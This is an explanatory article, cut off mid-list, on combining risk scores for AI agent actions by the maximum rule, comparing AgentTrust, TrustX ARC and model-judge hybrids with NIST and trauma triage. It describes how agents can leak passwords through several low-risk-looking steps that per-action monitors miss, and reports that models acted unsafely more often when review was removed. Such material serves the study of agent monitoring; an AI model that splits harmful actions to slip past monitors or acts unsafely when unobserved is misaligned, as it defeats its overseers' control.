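# The costs of worst-case risk classification for AI agent actions

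## What is the maximum rule, and how do agent safety systems use it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using software tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and query databases. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so developers often put a checking layer between the agent and its tools. The layer gives each proposed action a risk level, which determines whether the action runs, stops, or waits for a person. Because an action can do harm in several ways, many of these layers give it several scores, which they then have to combine into one level.

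The maximum rule, also known as worst-case aggregation, sets an action's overall risk level to the highest level that any one dimension, rule or detector gives it. One serious warning is therefore enough to stop an action, even if that warning is mistaken.

### One action, three risk levels

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy the online copy of an open-source project. The agent proposes to delete thirty old branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from the remote server. A scoring sheet rates actions from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on reversibility, reach and data sensitivity. The deletion scores 3 on reversibility because the work is lost if nobody holds another copy. It scores 1 on reach because the branches all belong to the developer, and 1 on data sensitivity because the code is public.

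Here, results below 1.5 count as low, those from 1.5 up to 2.5 as medium, and those of 2.5 or more as high. The weights in the last row reflect the priorities of a designer who cares most about data leaks.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | highest of 3, 1, 1 | 3 | High |
| Average | (3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 | 1.67 | Medium |
| Weighted sum | 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 | 1.4 | Low |

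A different designer, who put half the weight on reversibility and a quarter on each of the others, would get 2.0 and call the action medium. The maximum needs no weights, so designers don't have to argue over them. But it also ignores every score below the highest. Wiping a bank's customer database, which scores 3 on all three dimensions, gets the same level as clearing out the old branches. Of the 27 possible combinations of three scores, 19 contain at least one 3 and are high under the maximum, while only four are high under the average.

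The dimensions capture different things, and one alone can matter a great deal. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when one feature of a risky situation changes and the rest stays as close as possible to the original. It varied six features, including scale, oversight and reversibility. When the change removed any chance to review an action before it took effect, models acted unsafely in 52.3% of the cases they had previously handled safely. That figure describes the models' behaviour and does not settle how a checking layer should combine its scores.

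Scores also depend on the details of an action, since the same tool can do both trivial and drastic things. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on agents built from small language models, sorts tool calls into four tiers by reversibility and "blast radius", or how much a call can affect. It puts adding a private calendar event in the second-lowest tier and deleting a recurring event in the highest. A call that only reads data can move from the lowest tier to one of the upper two if its arguments broaden its scope.

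### Counting right and wrong flags

Escalation means holding an action until a reviewer, usually a person, approves or rejects it. The table shows 1,000 invented actions passing through a system that escalates everything it flags.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and escalated | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful before any screening, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the system flags, here 98 of 980, or 10%. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it fails to flag, here 2 of 20, also 10%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, here 18 of 116, or about 16%. The system sends its reviewers more than five harmless actions for every harmful one, even though it classifies 90% of each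 kind correctly.

Two further terms come from emergency medicine, where triage means sorting patients by urgency. Over-triage means giving a case a higher level of attention than it needs, and under-triage means giving it a lower one. The system in the table over-triages 98 actions and under-triages two. Published rates use different denominators, so the same errors can produce very different rates. The 98 over-triaged actions are 10% of the harmless actions but 84% of the escalated ones. The two under-triaged actions are 10% of the harmful actions but 0.2% of the actions the system let through.

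Review capacity is the number of escalations that reviewers can examine in a given period without losing accuracy or building up a queue. If the 1,000 actions take place in one day and reviewers can handle 60 escalations a day, the system sends them almost twice as many as they can properly examine. This affects net safety, which is the expected harm the whole system prevents after accounting for reviewer errors, delays and users who switch the protection off. Because the system flags 18 of the 20 harmful actions, reviewers can stop at most 18.

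A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequency, so that about one in ten of the actions scored 10% proves harmful. A level such as "high" doesn't indicate how often actions at that level prove harmful. For the old branches, it means only that somebody classed remote deletion as hard to undo.

### Where a system takes a maximum

The branch example takes the maximum across dimensions, the different kinds of risk in one action. A system can also take it across detectors, using the most severe result when a list of forbidden patterns, a trained classifier and a language model all check the same action. It can take the maximum across the steps of a session, so that the worst event so far sets the level for what comes next, or across the agents in a group, so that the riskiest agent sets the level for all of them. A designer can use any of these alone, and combining several gives an action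 more ways to reach the top level.

The maximum rule can also underestimate the risk of a session or group. An agent might read a file of passwords, encode its contents and then send some data to an outside server. Each step may get a low score, so the maximum is low too, even though together the steps could leak the passwords. In a related argument about certifying agents for banks, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) says every deployed combination of capabilities needs its own assessment, because capabilities working together can change what an agent can do. The paper's proposal also includes a worst-case rule, under which an agent that fails one safety floor (a minimum it must meet) gets no certificate, however good its average performance.

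### TrustX ARC: one tier for a whole agent

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, set out a scheme in July 2026 for organisations that need to decide how strictly to govern the agents they build. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

- autonomy, decision scope, action authority, and authority over other agents;
- system reach, blast radius, reversibility, and "temporal coupling" (whether actions chain together or feed back on themselves);
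- memory, data sensitivity, the risk that harmless pieces of data add up to something sensitive, and the number of routes by which data can leave.

The assessor also picks one of five autonomy levels, from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch. The tier then follows from these conditions:

- Tier 3 (high): any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is L5.
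- Tier 2 (medium): the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy levels L3 and L4 also lift a borderline case from low to medium.
- Tier 1 (low): every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

Liu and colleagues keep the average to separate medium from low, but it never changes the tier. The average can reach 1.5 only if some dimension has scored 2 or more. Apart from the autonomy levels, the maximum alone determines the tier.

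Their illustrative scores for seven common types of agent show how much the maximum can differ from the average. The scores describe typical profiles and do not come from an audit of deployed systems.

| Type of agent | Average score | Highest score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 2.33 | 3 | 3 |
| Tool-using agent | 2.08 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical agent (vehicle, robot) | 1.92 | 3 | 3 |
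| Decision support | 1.42 | 3 | 3 |
| Transaction agent | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | 2 | 2 |
| Code autocomplete | 1.17 | 2 | 2 |

Four of the seven systems have an average score below 1.5, but none of them is in Tier 1. The decision-support system only gives advice, leaves the final decision to a person, and scores 1 on eight of the twelve dimensions. It is still in Tier 3, along with robots and autonomous agents, because it may handle regulated data such as medical or financial records. Even the autocomplete tool, whose suggestions have no effect until a programmer accepts them, is classified as medium-risk.

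Liu and colleagues use the maximum rule because "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property". They also apply it to groups of agents. A multi-agent system gets the highest tier among its members, because a high-risk agent can pass its effects on to the others.

Tier 3 agents require outside validation, continuous monitoring, reporting to regulators and, in some cases, board approval before deployment. These controls don't delay individual actions. An organisation that rates an agent too high applies one set of unneeded controls, at least until the next assessment. The burden grows if the organisation also requires human approval for every action by a Tier 3 agent, because even harmless actions then have to wait for approval.

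### AgentTrust: a level for each action

*AgentTrust* (Yang, May 2026) describes an open-source tool that examines every action just before it runs. The tool returns a risk level (none, low, medium, high or critical) and a verdict (allow, warn, block or review). Actions with an "allow" or "warn" verdict go ahead. "Review" is escalation as defined above, except that a second automatic policy can take the person's place.

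1. *Rewriting.* The tool produces variants of a shell command that strip away disguises. If a command stores the word "rm" under another name and then calls that name, one variant shows the plain deletion command. There are nine rewriting strategies, and none of them executes anything.
2. *Analysis.* The tool searches every variant for 42 risk patterns. An analyser sets a level from what it finds and from the type of action; access to credentials, for example, starts at medium and reading a file at none.
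3. *Rules.* The tool compares the action with 170 rules and keeps the harshest verdict and the highest risk level among those that match. The action's level is now the higher of the rules' level and the analyser's.
4. *Session history.* The tool checks the session so far against seven attack sequences, such as reading sensitive data, encoding it and sending it out. When enough steps of a sequence have occurred in order, it raises an alert with a risk level of its own, and the action takes that level if it is higher.
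5. *Model judge.* If the rules returned "review", or "warn" without a session alert, the tool can ask a language model for a second opinion. It keeps the more severe of the two results.

Step 4 scores the sequence of actions as a whole, so it catches risks that a plain maximum over individual actions would miss. For example, it rates data theft carried out in three minor-looking actions as "critical". Yang's description is not quite consistent about what happens next. The published algorithm raises only the risk level at this point, but in the worked example the tool blocks the third action.

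Yang's experiments also use the judge on more actions than the algorithm does. In the version Yang tested, the judge checked every action that the rules had not already blocked, including those the rules had allowed. This caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms. Yang's false-positive rate counts any verdict other than "allow" on a safe action. Because that includes warnings, which let the action run, the rate is not the share of harmless actions sent to a reviewer.

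Yang points to a useful guarantee in taking the maximum over rewritten variants: adding a rewriting strategy can expose a risk but never hide one. Every later step can also only raise the risk level, which is a drawback when an earlier rating is too high. If a clumsy rule rates the deletion of old branches as high-risk, a judge that recognises it as routine housekeeping cannot lower the rating. The tool also escalates when it fails, returning "review" if it hits an internal error or cannot reach the judge. The one exception to this caution is the default, which allows an action that matches no rule and no risk pattern.

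Because AgentTrust rates single actions, an overly broad rule causes a mistake each time an agent takes an action the rule covers, whereas ARC's assessors make their mistake once per agent.

### The high-water mark in US information security

US federal agencies have used a maximum rule, called the "high-water mark", to classify their computer systems for two decades. The rule comes from two National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standards.

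NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or FIPS 199, requires agencies to rate each type of information they hold on three objectives: confidentiality, integrity (protection against improper changes) and availability. Each rating is low, moderate or high, depending on how much damage a loss would do. For each objective, a system gets the highest rating of any information on it. In one of the standard's examples, a purchasing system holds contract information rated moderate, moderate and low, and office records rated low on all three, so the system is rated moderate, moderate and low.

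NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, also takes a maximum across the objectives: a system's overall impact level is the highest of its ratings for the three objectives. The purchasing system is therefore moderate overall. FIPS 199 also describes a power plant's control system, which its managers rate moderate for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. Under FIPS 200, that system is high-impact. The overall level determines the starting set of security controls, which NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) provides for each level.

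NIST's reason, unlike the one behind ARC, is that the three objectives depend on each other, so a breach of one usually affects the others. For instance, an intruder who can alter the list of authorised users can soon read the confidential files. Harms may not be connected this way across the dimensions that designers use for agents. Permanently deleting a public branch, for example, does not make its contents more sensitive.

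A three-level rating is coarse, and NIST lets agencies refine it. For example, they can split moderate systems into low-moderate, moderate-moderate and high-moderate, according to myctrl.tools' copy of the NIST control, *RA-2(1) Impact-Level Prioritization*.

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which writes the equivalent rules for US military and intelligence systems, went further and rejected the maximum across objectives. Its *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2014) keeps all three ratings, as does the 2022 successor, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems*. The committee explains that keeping three ratings lets an agency match protections to the objective that needs them and leaves less to adjust afterwards. The power plant would stay at moderate, high, high, and would not start with the strictest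 confidentiality controls just because its power supply matters. The committee did keep the maximum across types of information, so one highly secret file still sets the confidentiality rating of the whole system that holds it.

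## How many harmless actions does the maximum rule escalate?

Under the maximum rule, a harmless action runs only if every check passes it, so each added check brings its own false alarms. The number of harmless actions the rule escalates depends on how many checks there are, how often each one wrongly flags a harmless action, and whether they flag the same ones.

### From one check to twelve

Call the false-alarm rate of a single check f. The check passes a harmless action with probability 1 − f. Suppose the checks err independently, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. Then k checks all pass the action with probability (1 − f)^k, and the maximum rule flags it with probability

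1 − (1 − f)^k

If there are twelve independent checks, one for each ARC dimension, and each has a 10% false-alarm rate, a harmless action has a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of passing them all. The maximum rule therefore escalates the other 72% of harmless actions. Halving each check's false-alarm rate to 5% only reduces that share to 46%.

| Number of checks | Each flags 1% of harmless actions | Each flags 5% | Each flags 10% |
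|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 6 | 6% | 26% | 47% |
| 12 | 11% | 46% | 72% |

If the checks have different false-alarm rates, their pass rates still multiply. The combined false-alarm rate can never be lower than that of the worst check. Yang also tested NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit designed for chatbots, as a checker of agent actions on AgentTrust's 300-scenario benchmark. It flagged 96.2% of the harmless actions, so any maximum rule that included it would flag at least that many.

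The formula also applies to the steps of a session. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026), a study of attacks whose parts are spread across a multi-agent system, uses it for a monitor that flags a whole session as soon as one step looks suspicious. Such a monitor catches more attacks when it inspects more steps, but unless the extra steps contain new evidence, the gain comes from having more chances to raise an alarm, whether true or false. The argument doesn't apply to monitors that assess the steps together.

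A designer can compensate by raising the threshold for each check, but the checks then catch fewer harmful actions. For twelve independent checks to flag only 10% of harmless actions in total, each one may flag only 0.87%. Suppose the scores of harmless actions on some dimension follow a bell curve, and the scores of harmful actions follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. Reducing the share of harmless actions flagged on that dimension from 10% to 0.87% then reduces the share of harmful actions caught from 76% to 35%.

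*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found the same trade-off in software that detects changes in the data reaching a machine-learning model. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Applying it cut false alarms in all three statistical detectors but made them worse at detecting real changes.

### When checks make the same mistakes

Checks on an agent's action usually read the same text, so they are rarely independent. If twelve checks, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, agreed perfectly, they would all flag the same harmless actions. The combined false-alarm rate would stay at 10%, but the eleven extra checks would add no information.

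When the checks partly agree, the total falls in between. Suppose a fifth of harmless actions look odd, perhaps because they contain a long command or an unfamiliar server name. Each check flags a random half of these and no other harmless actions, so its false-alarm rate is 10%. Together, twelve such checks flag almost all the odd-looking actions, or about 20% of harmless actions, compared with 72% if the checks were independent. The correlation between any two checks in this example is only 0.44.

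Dependence between checks can also raise the total share of harmless actions escalated. If no two checks ever flag the same harmless action, their rates add, so twelve checks that each flag 5% of harmless actions escalate 60% in total. A designer who knows only the individual rates can therefore conclude only that the total is between 5% and 60%.

Measurements on agents show that flags overlap somewhat, but not enough to remove the problem. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests monitors meant to catch an agent leaking information. With a 5% flag rate per call, 69% of episodes would contain at least one flag if flags were independent. The actual figure was 59%, because flags cluster in the same episodes. This clustering reduces the number of episodes interrupted by a system that halts the agent at the first flag, but it doesn't reduce the workload of a reviewer who checks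 every flagged call, since that depends on the rate per call.

The best evidence on combining different kinds of checks comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a follow-up to AgentTrust that tested the tool's rules and five model judges on the same labelled actions. On 246 harmless actions, the rules raised 17 false alarms, and so did a judge from the company DeepSeek. Both flagged six of the same actions, so a system that acted on either would flag 28, compared with about 33 if their errors were independent and 17 if they were identical. All six were commands that resembled data theft or probing. Each of the other four judges shared at most one false alarm with the rules, so combining any of them with the rules would add nearly all of that judge's false alarms to the total.

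Overlap also affects misses. A harmful action gets past the maximum rule only if every check misses it, so adding independent checks would reduce misses quickly. In Yang's data, the rules missed 13.4% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked, and one judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% tended to miss the same actions, so 5.2% got past both instead of the expected 1.1%. Adding the second judge therefore prevented about half of the first judge's misses, rather than the nine-tenths expected under independence.

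### Why the highest of several unbiased scores is too high

The formula treats a check as a yes-or-no test. Many systems instead take the maximum of graded scores, which introduces an error that no individual score has.

A harmless action might have a true risk of 3 out of 10 on each of five dimensions. In this example, the scoring program's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The maximum rule uses the highest score, which here is the one with the largest upward error. The largest of five such errors averages 1.16, so the overall score averages 4.16, even though each individual score is unbiased. With twelve dimensions at the same true risk, the largest error averages 1.63 and the overall score averages 4.63. Taking the mean of the scores instead would give 3 on average in both cases.

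If the system escalates at 5 points, a single score would wrongly cross that threshold 2.3% of the time. With f set to 2.3%, the k-check formula gives a rate of 11% for the maximum of five scores and 24% for the maximum of twelve.

Correlated errors reduce the bias. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, the excess for twelve dimensions falls from 1.63 to 1.15, and with identical errors it disappears.

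The bias mainly affects actions whose scores are all similar, which is typical of harmless ones. A dangerous action might have a true risk of 8 on one dimension and 3 on the other eleven. Its maximum almost always comes from the dangerous dimension, so its overall score averages almost exactly 8. The harmless action above averages 4.63 instead of 3. The true gap of five points between the two actions therefore shrinks to about 3.4, which makes it harder to find a threshold that separates them.

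Scales with only a few levels have a further problem. On ARC's scale from 1 to 3, an assessor who misjudges a dimension that deserves a 1 can only err upwards. If an assessor wrongly gave a 3 on 2% of such dimensions, at random, about 22% of the agents that deserve a 1 on every dimension would end up in Tier 3.

### AgentTrust with a second opinion

In the first AgentTrust paper, Yang compared the rules alone with a hybrid. In the hybrid, a model judge (DeepSeek-V3) also checks every action the rules have not blocked, and the harsher of the two verdicts applies.

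Warnings on harmless actions again count as false alarms, and dangerous actions that run with a warning count as misses. Yang gives the percentages, and the counts come from multiplying them by the number of scenarios of each kind.

| Benchmark | Error | Rules alone | Rules and judge, harsher verdict kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 630 scenarios | Misses | 6.4% (22 of 344) | 0.3% (1 of 344) |
| 630 scenarios | False alarms | 2.1% (4 of 188) | 4.8% (9 of 188) |
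| 300 scenarios | Misses | 5.4% (7 of 129) | 0.8% (1 of 129) |
| 300 scenarios | False alarms | 2.3% (3 of 133) | 9.0% (12 of 133) |

The hybrid caught nearly everything, but false alarms more than doubled on the larger benchmark, from 4 with the rules alone to 9, and quadrupled on the smaller, from 3 to 12. The judge alone wrongly flagged 6 harmless actions on the larger benchmark and 10 on the smaller. On each benchmark, the hybrid raised only one fewer false alarm than the judge and the rules combined.

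Yang examined the disagreements and found that the judge rated ordinary commands as risky when their form was slightly unusual, such as copying files to a staging server (a machine for trying out software before release). These ratings were understandable because the judge had no information about the project's policies or which machines were for testing. A human reviewer may well know these things, but sees the action only after the system has escalated it.

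The false-alarm rate also leaves out some unnecessary escalations. The 630 scenarios include 98 borderline actions for which the right verdict is "warn", and these count towards neither error rate. Misses and false alarms together fell from 26 to 10, but the number of scenarios with exactly the right verdict also fell, from 601 (95.4%) to 570 (90.5%). Most of the new mistakes must therefore be among the borderline actions. The published figures imply that the judge raised at least 26 of the 98 from a correct "warn" to "review" or "block". All of these would have run under the rules alone.

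There are several reasons not to read these rates as estimates for a working system:

- *Labels.* Yang assigned the labels on the 300-scenario set, and Yang's project team wrote the 630-scenario set. Other people might draw the line between harmless and borderline elsewhere.
- *Patched rules.* When one of the 630 scenarios exposed a gap, Yang added a rule and kept the scenario in the test. This flatters the rules and probably understates what the judge contributes.
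- *Small numbers.* The rise in false alarms on the larger set amounts to five scenarios.
- *Share of dangerous cases.* About 55% of the 630 scenarios are dangerous. Yang made the share high on purpose, to put the tool's blocking to the test.

A later test suggests how much the patching matters. In June 2026 Yang ran the same rules on 189 new scenarios about cloud services, databases and software supply chains, with labels that an outside annotator had confirmed. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions and flagged 22.4% of the harmless ones. A hybrid that keeps the harsher verdict would flag all of those harmless actions too.

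The choice of judge matters just as much. Using the same prompt on the 630-scenario set, Yang measured false-alarm rates from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 19.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Results can also vary for the same model. In the October study, Yang collected verdicts twice, under different conditions, from a model recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6. It flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions the first time and 76 the second. Designers therefore can't rely on a single measurement of a judge's false-alarm rate.

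Yang's first paper recommended the hybrid for settings where a missed attack would be very harmful, and the rules alone for everyday programming tools, where each needless interruption annoys the user. The June paper reports that this hybrid "hurt" and replaces it with one that acts on the judge's warnings only when the judge is confident.

### The same error rates in everyday traffic

Benchmark designers choose how many dangerous actions to include, and they should include many when measuring misses. Jarmak (2026) illustrates this in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* with 1,000 items, of which 950 are routine, 30 borderline and 20 defective. A sample of 100 in those proportions contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Taking 40 items of each kind gives a steadier estimate, but the tester then has to reweight the results to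 match the real proportions. AgentTrust's published rates need the same reweighting before anyone can use them to predict a reviewer's workload.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful (a base rate of 0.1%), and the rates from the 630-scenario set hold.

- *Rules alone.* The rules flag 2.1% of the 9,990 harmless actions, which is about 210, and catch 93.6% of the 10 harmful ones, or 9.4 on average. Precision is 9.4 out of 219, or about 4%.
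- *Rules and judge.* The hybrid flags 4.8% of the harmless actions, about 480, and catches 99.7% of the harmful ones, or just under 10. Precision is 10 out of 490, or about 2%.

The judge therefore adds about 270 false alarms and prevents about 0.6 misses, or about 440 extra false alarms for each extra catch. With the rates from the 300-scenario set, it would add about 670 false alarms for roughly half an extra catch, and precision would fall from 4% to 1%.

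These figures count every false alarm as an escalation, although some were warnings or blocks. They also leave out borderline actions, which would add more escalations.

The outcome depends heavily on the base rate, because the extra false alarms grow with the number of harmless actions and the extra catches with the number of harmful ones. If p is the base rate, the number of extra false alarms per extra catch is

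(0.027 ÷ 0.061) × (1 − p) ÷ p

The first fraction is the rise in the false-alarm rate divided by the fall in the miss rate. It describes the two systems being compared, while the rest of the expression describes only the traffic.

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Extra false alarms | Extra catches | Extra false alarms per extra catch | Precision, rules alone | Precision, rules and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
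| 1 | 270 | 0.06 | 4,400 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 270 | 0.6 | 440 | 4% | 2% |
| 100 | 267 | 6 | 44 | 31% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 243 | 61 | 4 | 83% | 70% |
| 6,466 (as in the benchmark) | 95 | 394 | 0.24 | 99% | 97% |

The last row uses the benchmark's own mix of 344 dangerous and 188 harmless actions, where the judge makes four extra catches for every extra false alarm. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, the same error rates produce hundreds of false alarms per catch. Whether the catches are worth the false alarms depends on how much harm a miss does and on what reviewers do with the extra flags.

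Opinions differ on which row is realistic. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, uses a test set in which 8.1% of cases are rogue and calls that rate realistic. Its best detector, a language model, catches 95.4% of the rogue cases and flags 5.6% of the harmless ones, so about 60% of its alarms are correct. A pattern-matching detector catches 86% but flags 78% of the harmless cases, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. If one case in 1,000 were rogue, under 2% of the language model's alarms would be correct, even with the same detection and false-alarm rates.

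## How much over-triage do trauma systems accept, and on what grounds?

Trauma surgeons also let a single warning sign trigger the highest level of attention, and they have specified what percentage of false alarms they will accept in return. The meaning of these percentages depends on what they are percentages of and on how many patients are seriously injured, so other fields can't simply adopt them as a standard.

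### One criterion is enough

An injured American who calls an ambulance goes through two rounds of sorting. First, in field triage, the ambulance crew chooses between an ordinary hospital and a trauma centre, which has surgeons and specialists available around the clock. Then, in trauma team activation, staff at the trauma centre decide how large a team should meet the patient, often based on the crew's radio report.

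Both groups work from checklists, and one tick is enough. Schellenberg, in *Trauma Team Activation*, explains that a trauma centre mobilises people and equipment in advance when a patient meets "one or more" of the criteria. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) sets the conditions that a hospital must meet for the College to verify it as a trauma centre. In the July 2025 revision, the criteria for the highest level of activation must include these eight:

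- blood pressure below 90 in an adult, or below the limit for a child's age;
- a gunshot wound to the neck, chest or abdomen;
- a score below 9 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness from 3 to 15;
- a breathing tube inserted before the patient reached hospital;
- trouble breathing, or an urgent need for help to keep the airway open;
- a transfer from another hospital with a blood transfusion still under way;
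- a transfer from another hospital with continuing trouble breathing;
- the emergency physician's own judgement.

A patient with a gunshot wound to the abdomen gets the full trauma team even if blood pressure, breathing and consciousness are all normal. This is the maximum rule applied to medical criteria instead of risk dimensions.

Each criterion alone misses most seriously injured patients, which is the main reason for combining them. *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) collects the evidence on each one. Blood pressure below 90 identifies 19% of seriously injured patients and flags 5% of the others. An abnormally slow or fast breathing rate identifies 13% and flags 4%. If the two signs were independent, accepting either would identify 30% of the seriously injured and flag 9% of the rest. They probably overlap, so the real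 totals are likely lower. Even using every vital sign and visible injury on the list, crews would identify fewer than half of seriously injured patients. The guideline therefore adds criteria about the accident itself, such as a fall of more than 10 feet or ejection from a car, although these are weaker evidence of serious injury.

### Where the accepted rates come from

Hospitals can only count triage errors once they know who was seriously injured, and most use the Injury Severity Score to decide this. A coder grades the injuries in each body region, squares the grades of the three worst-injured regions and adds the squares. A total of 16 or more counts as major trauma. Hospitals thus use a maximum rule to decide whether to call the trauma team but a sum to judge that decision afterwards, and the two can disagree. An open leg fracture and a collapsed lung without symptoms, each graded 3,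 give a total of 18. *A regional trauma system to optimize the pre-hospital triage of trauma patients* uses this example and suggests that a general hospital could treat such a patient well. Conversely, Schellenberg points out that gunshot and stab wounds tend to affect one part of the body and so score low, which may understate how much care they need.

Davis, Dirks and colleagues (2017), in *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center*, compared the accepted rates in two editions of the College's manual. The 2006 edition gave a range of 25–50% for over-triage, on the ground that "it was generally agreed". The 2014 edition narrowed the range to 25–35%, with the words "Most agree". Both set the under-triage limit at 5%.

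These figures rest on expert agreement, and Davis and colleagues found no study that validated the ranges in either edition. There is good evidence for caring more about under-triage than over-triage. Newgard and colleagues cite a study in which seriously injured adults treated at top-level trauma centres had 20% lower hospital mortality than those treated at ordinary hospitals, and 25% lower mortality after a year. That justifies accepting some false alarms to avoid misses, but it doesn't establish whether a hospital should accept 25%, 35% or 50%.

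The American College of Surgeons has since replaced the 2014 edition and tells hospitals seeking verification to use only the 2022 edition. The older numbers are still cited. The 2021 field triage guideline gives the targets as at most 5% under-triage and at most 35% over-triage. According to Schellenberg, the College defines and monitors an acceptable rate of under-triage but only suggests a typical range for over-triage. The College says a further edition came out in October 2026 and takes effect in October 2027.

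### Same patients, different rates

Figures from Davis and colleagues' own hospital, a large trauma centre in Fresno, California, show how much the over-triage rate depends on the denominator. Over three years, 7,031 patients there qualified for some level of trauma response. The full team assembled for 1,874 of them, of whom 1,026 had major trauma and 848 did not. Another 1,256 patients with major trauma got a smaller response.

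The 848 over-triaged patients make up 45% of the full activations (one minus precision) but only 18% of the 4,749 patients without major trauma (the false-alarm rate). The 1,256 under-triaged patients make up 24% of everyone who did not get the full team but 55% of everyone with major trauma (the miss rate). The College's 2014 manual introduced a standard calculation, the Matrix method, which produces the 45% and the 24%.

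The table does the same for two other groups, using the published counts. The Swedish figures come from *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team activation criteria in Sweden* and cover the period before the criteria changed. The third group comes from *The Cost Of Overtriage* (Newgard, Staudenmayer and colleagues, 2013), which followed ambulance patients in seven regions of the western United States. In Fresno and Sweden, "flagged" means the full team assembled, while in the seven regions it means the patient met at least one field triage criterion.

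| | Fresno | Sweden | Seven US regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,031 | 1,187 | 301,214 |
| Seriously injured (base rate) | 32% | 8% | 4% |
| Over-triage, as a share of flagged patients | 45% | 71% | 86% |
| Over-triage, as a share of patients without serious injury | 18% | 10% | 16% |
| Under-triage, as a share of patients not flagged | 24% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Under-triage, as a share of seriously injured patients | 55% | 54% | 42% |

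Sweden and the seven regions meet the 5% limit for under-triage when the rate is calculated by the Matrix method. Yet the Swedish criteria did not trigger the full team for 50 of 93 severely injured patients, and the American criteria missed 5,173 of 12,382. The method divides the number of missed patients by the size of a group made up mostly of people with minor injuries, so including more of these people lowers the rate.

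The base rate has a similar effect on over-triage. The criteria in Fresno and the seven regions flagged almost the same share of patients without serious injuries, 18% and 16%, and those in the seven regions caught a larger share of the seriously injured. Even so, 86% of flagged patients in the seven regions were not seriously injured, compared with 45% in Fresno. The Fresno figures cover only patients who already qualified for some trauma response, and about a third of them had major trauma. The figures for the seven regions cover everyone ambulance crews carried to hospital after an injury, and only one in 25 was seriously injured.

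Researchers choose between the two denominators for practical reasons. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol in a Norwegian trauma centre* counts over-triage as a share of activations because the hospital also treats about 3,400 people a year with only minor injuries. Hardly any of them are candidates for the trauma team, and including them would make the rate look very low. *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage compared with logistic regression* counts over-triage as a share of minor cases because it tests prediction models on trauma registries, where the number of minor cases is known.

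The targets also use different denominators, though both set an upper limit of 35%. The Matrix method divides the number of over-triaged patients by the number of activations, while the 2021 guideline divides it by the number of patients with minor to moderate injuries. The field criteria in the seven regions are well within the limit under the guideline's definition, at 16%, but far exceed it if the denominator is the number of patients flagged.

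### Do hospitals meet the limits, and does it help?

Few trauma systems meet the American College of Surgeons' target of keeping under-triage below 5%. *Study: ACS' Recommendation for Trauma Patient Triage May Not Be Feasible*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises research on more than 93,000 adults first examined at non-trauma hospitals between 2001 and 2005, which found under-triage of 69% and over-triage of 53%. Meeting the target would have required a fivefold increase in transfers to trauma centres. *Undertriage of major trauma patients in the US emergency departments* estimated that 34% of major trauma patients nationally were under-triaged in 2010. The top two levels of trauma centre would have needed 51.5% more capacity to treat all major trauma patients.

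European hospitals that call the trauma team readily still miss patients. *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway* reports 81% over-triage and 15% under-triage. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* reports 76% over-triage and 20% under-triage at a Swiss centre. *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark* reports over-triage of 81% to 95% across four centres.

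The Fresno hospital exceeded both limits even though its staff followed the activation criteria in 99% of cases. Almost all of its errors therefore came from the criteria themselves or from how the Matrix method counts errors. Davis and colleagues blame the Matrix method, and two of their findings support this view.

- *Over-triaged patients who died.* Of the 848 patients whom the method counts as over-triaged, 112 died, a higher death rate than among correctly triaged patients. All but 12 of these patients were dead or dying on arrival. Doctors never had time to find all their injuries, so their severity scores stayed low. Reclassifying those 100 as correct activations would cut over-triage from 45% to 40%.
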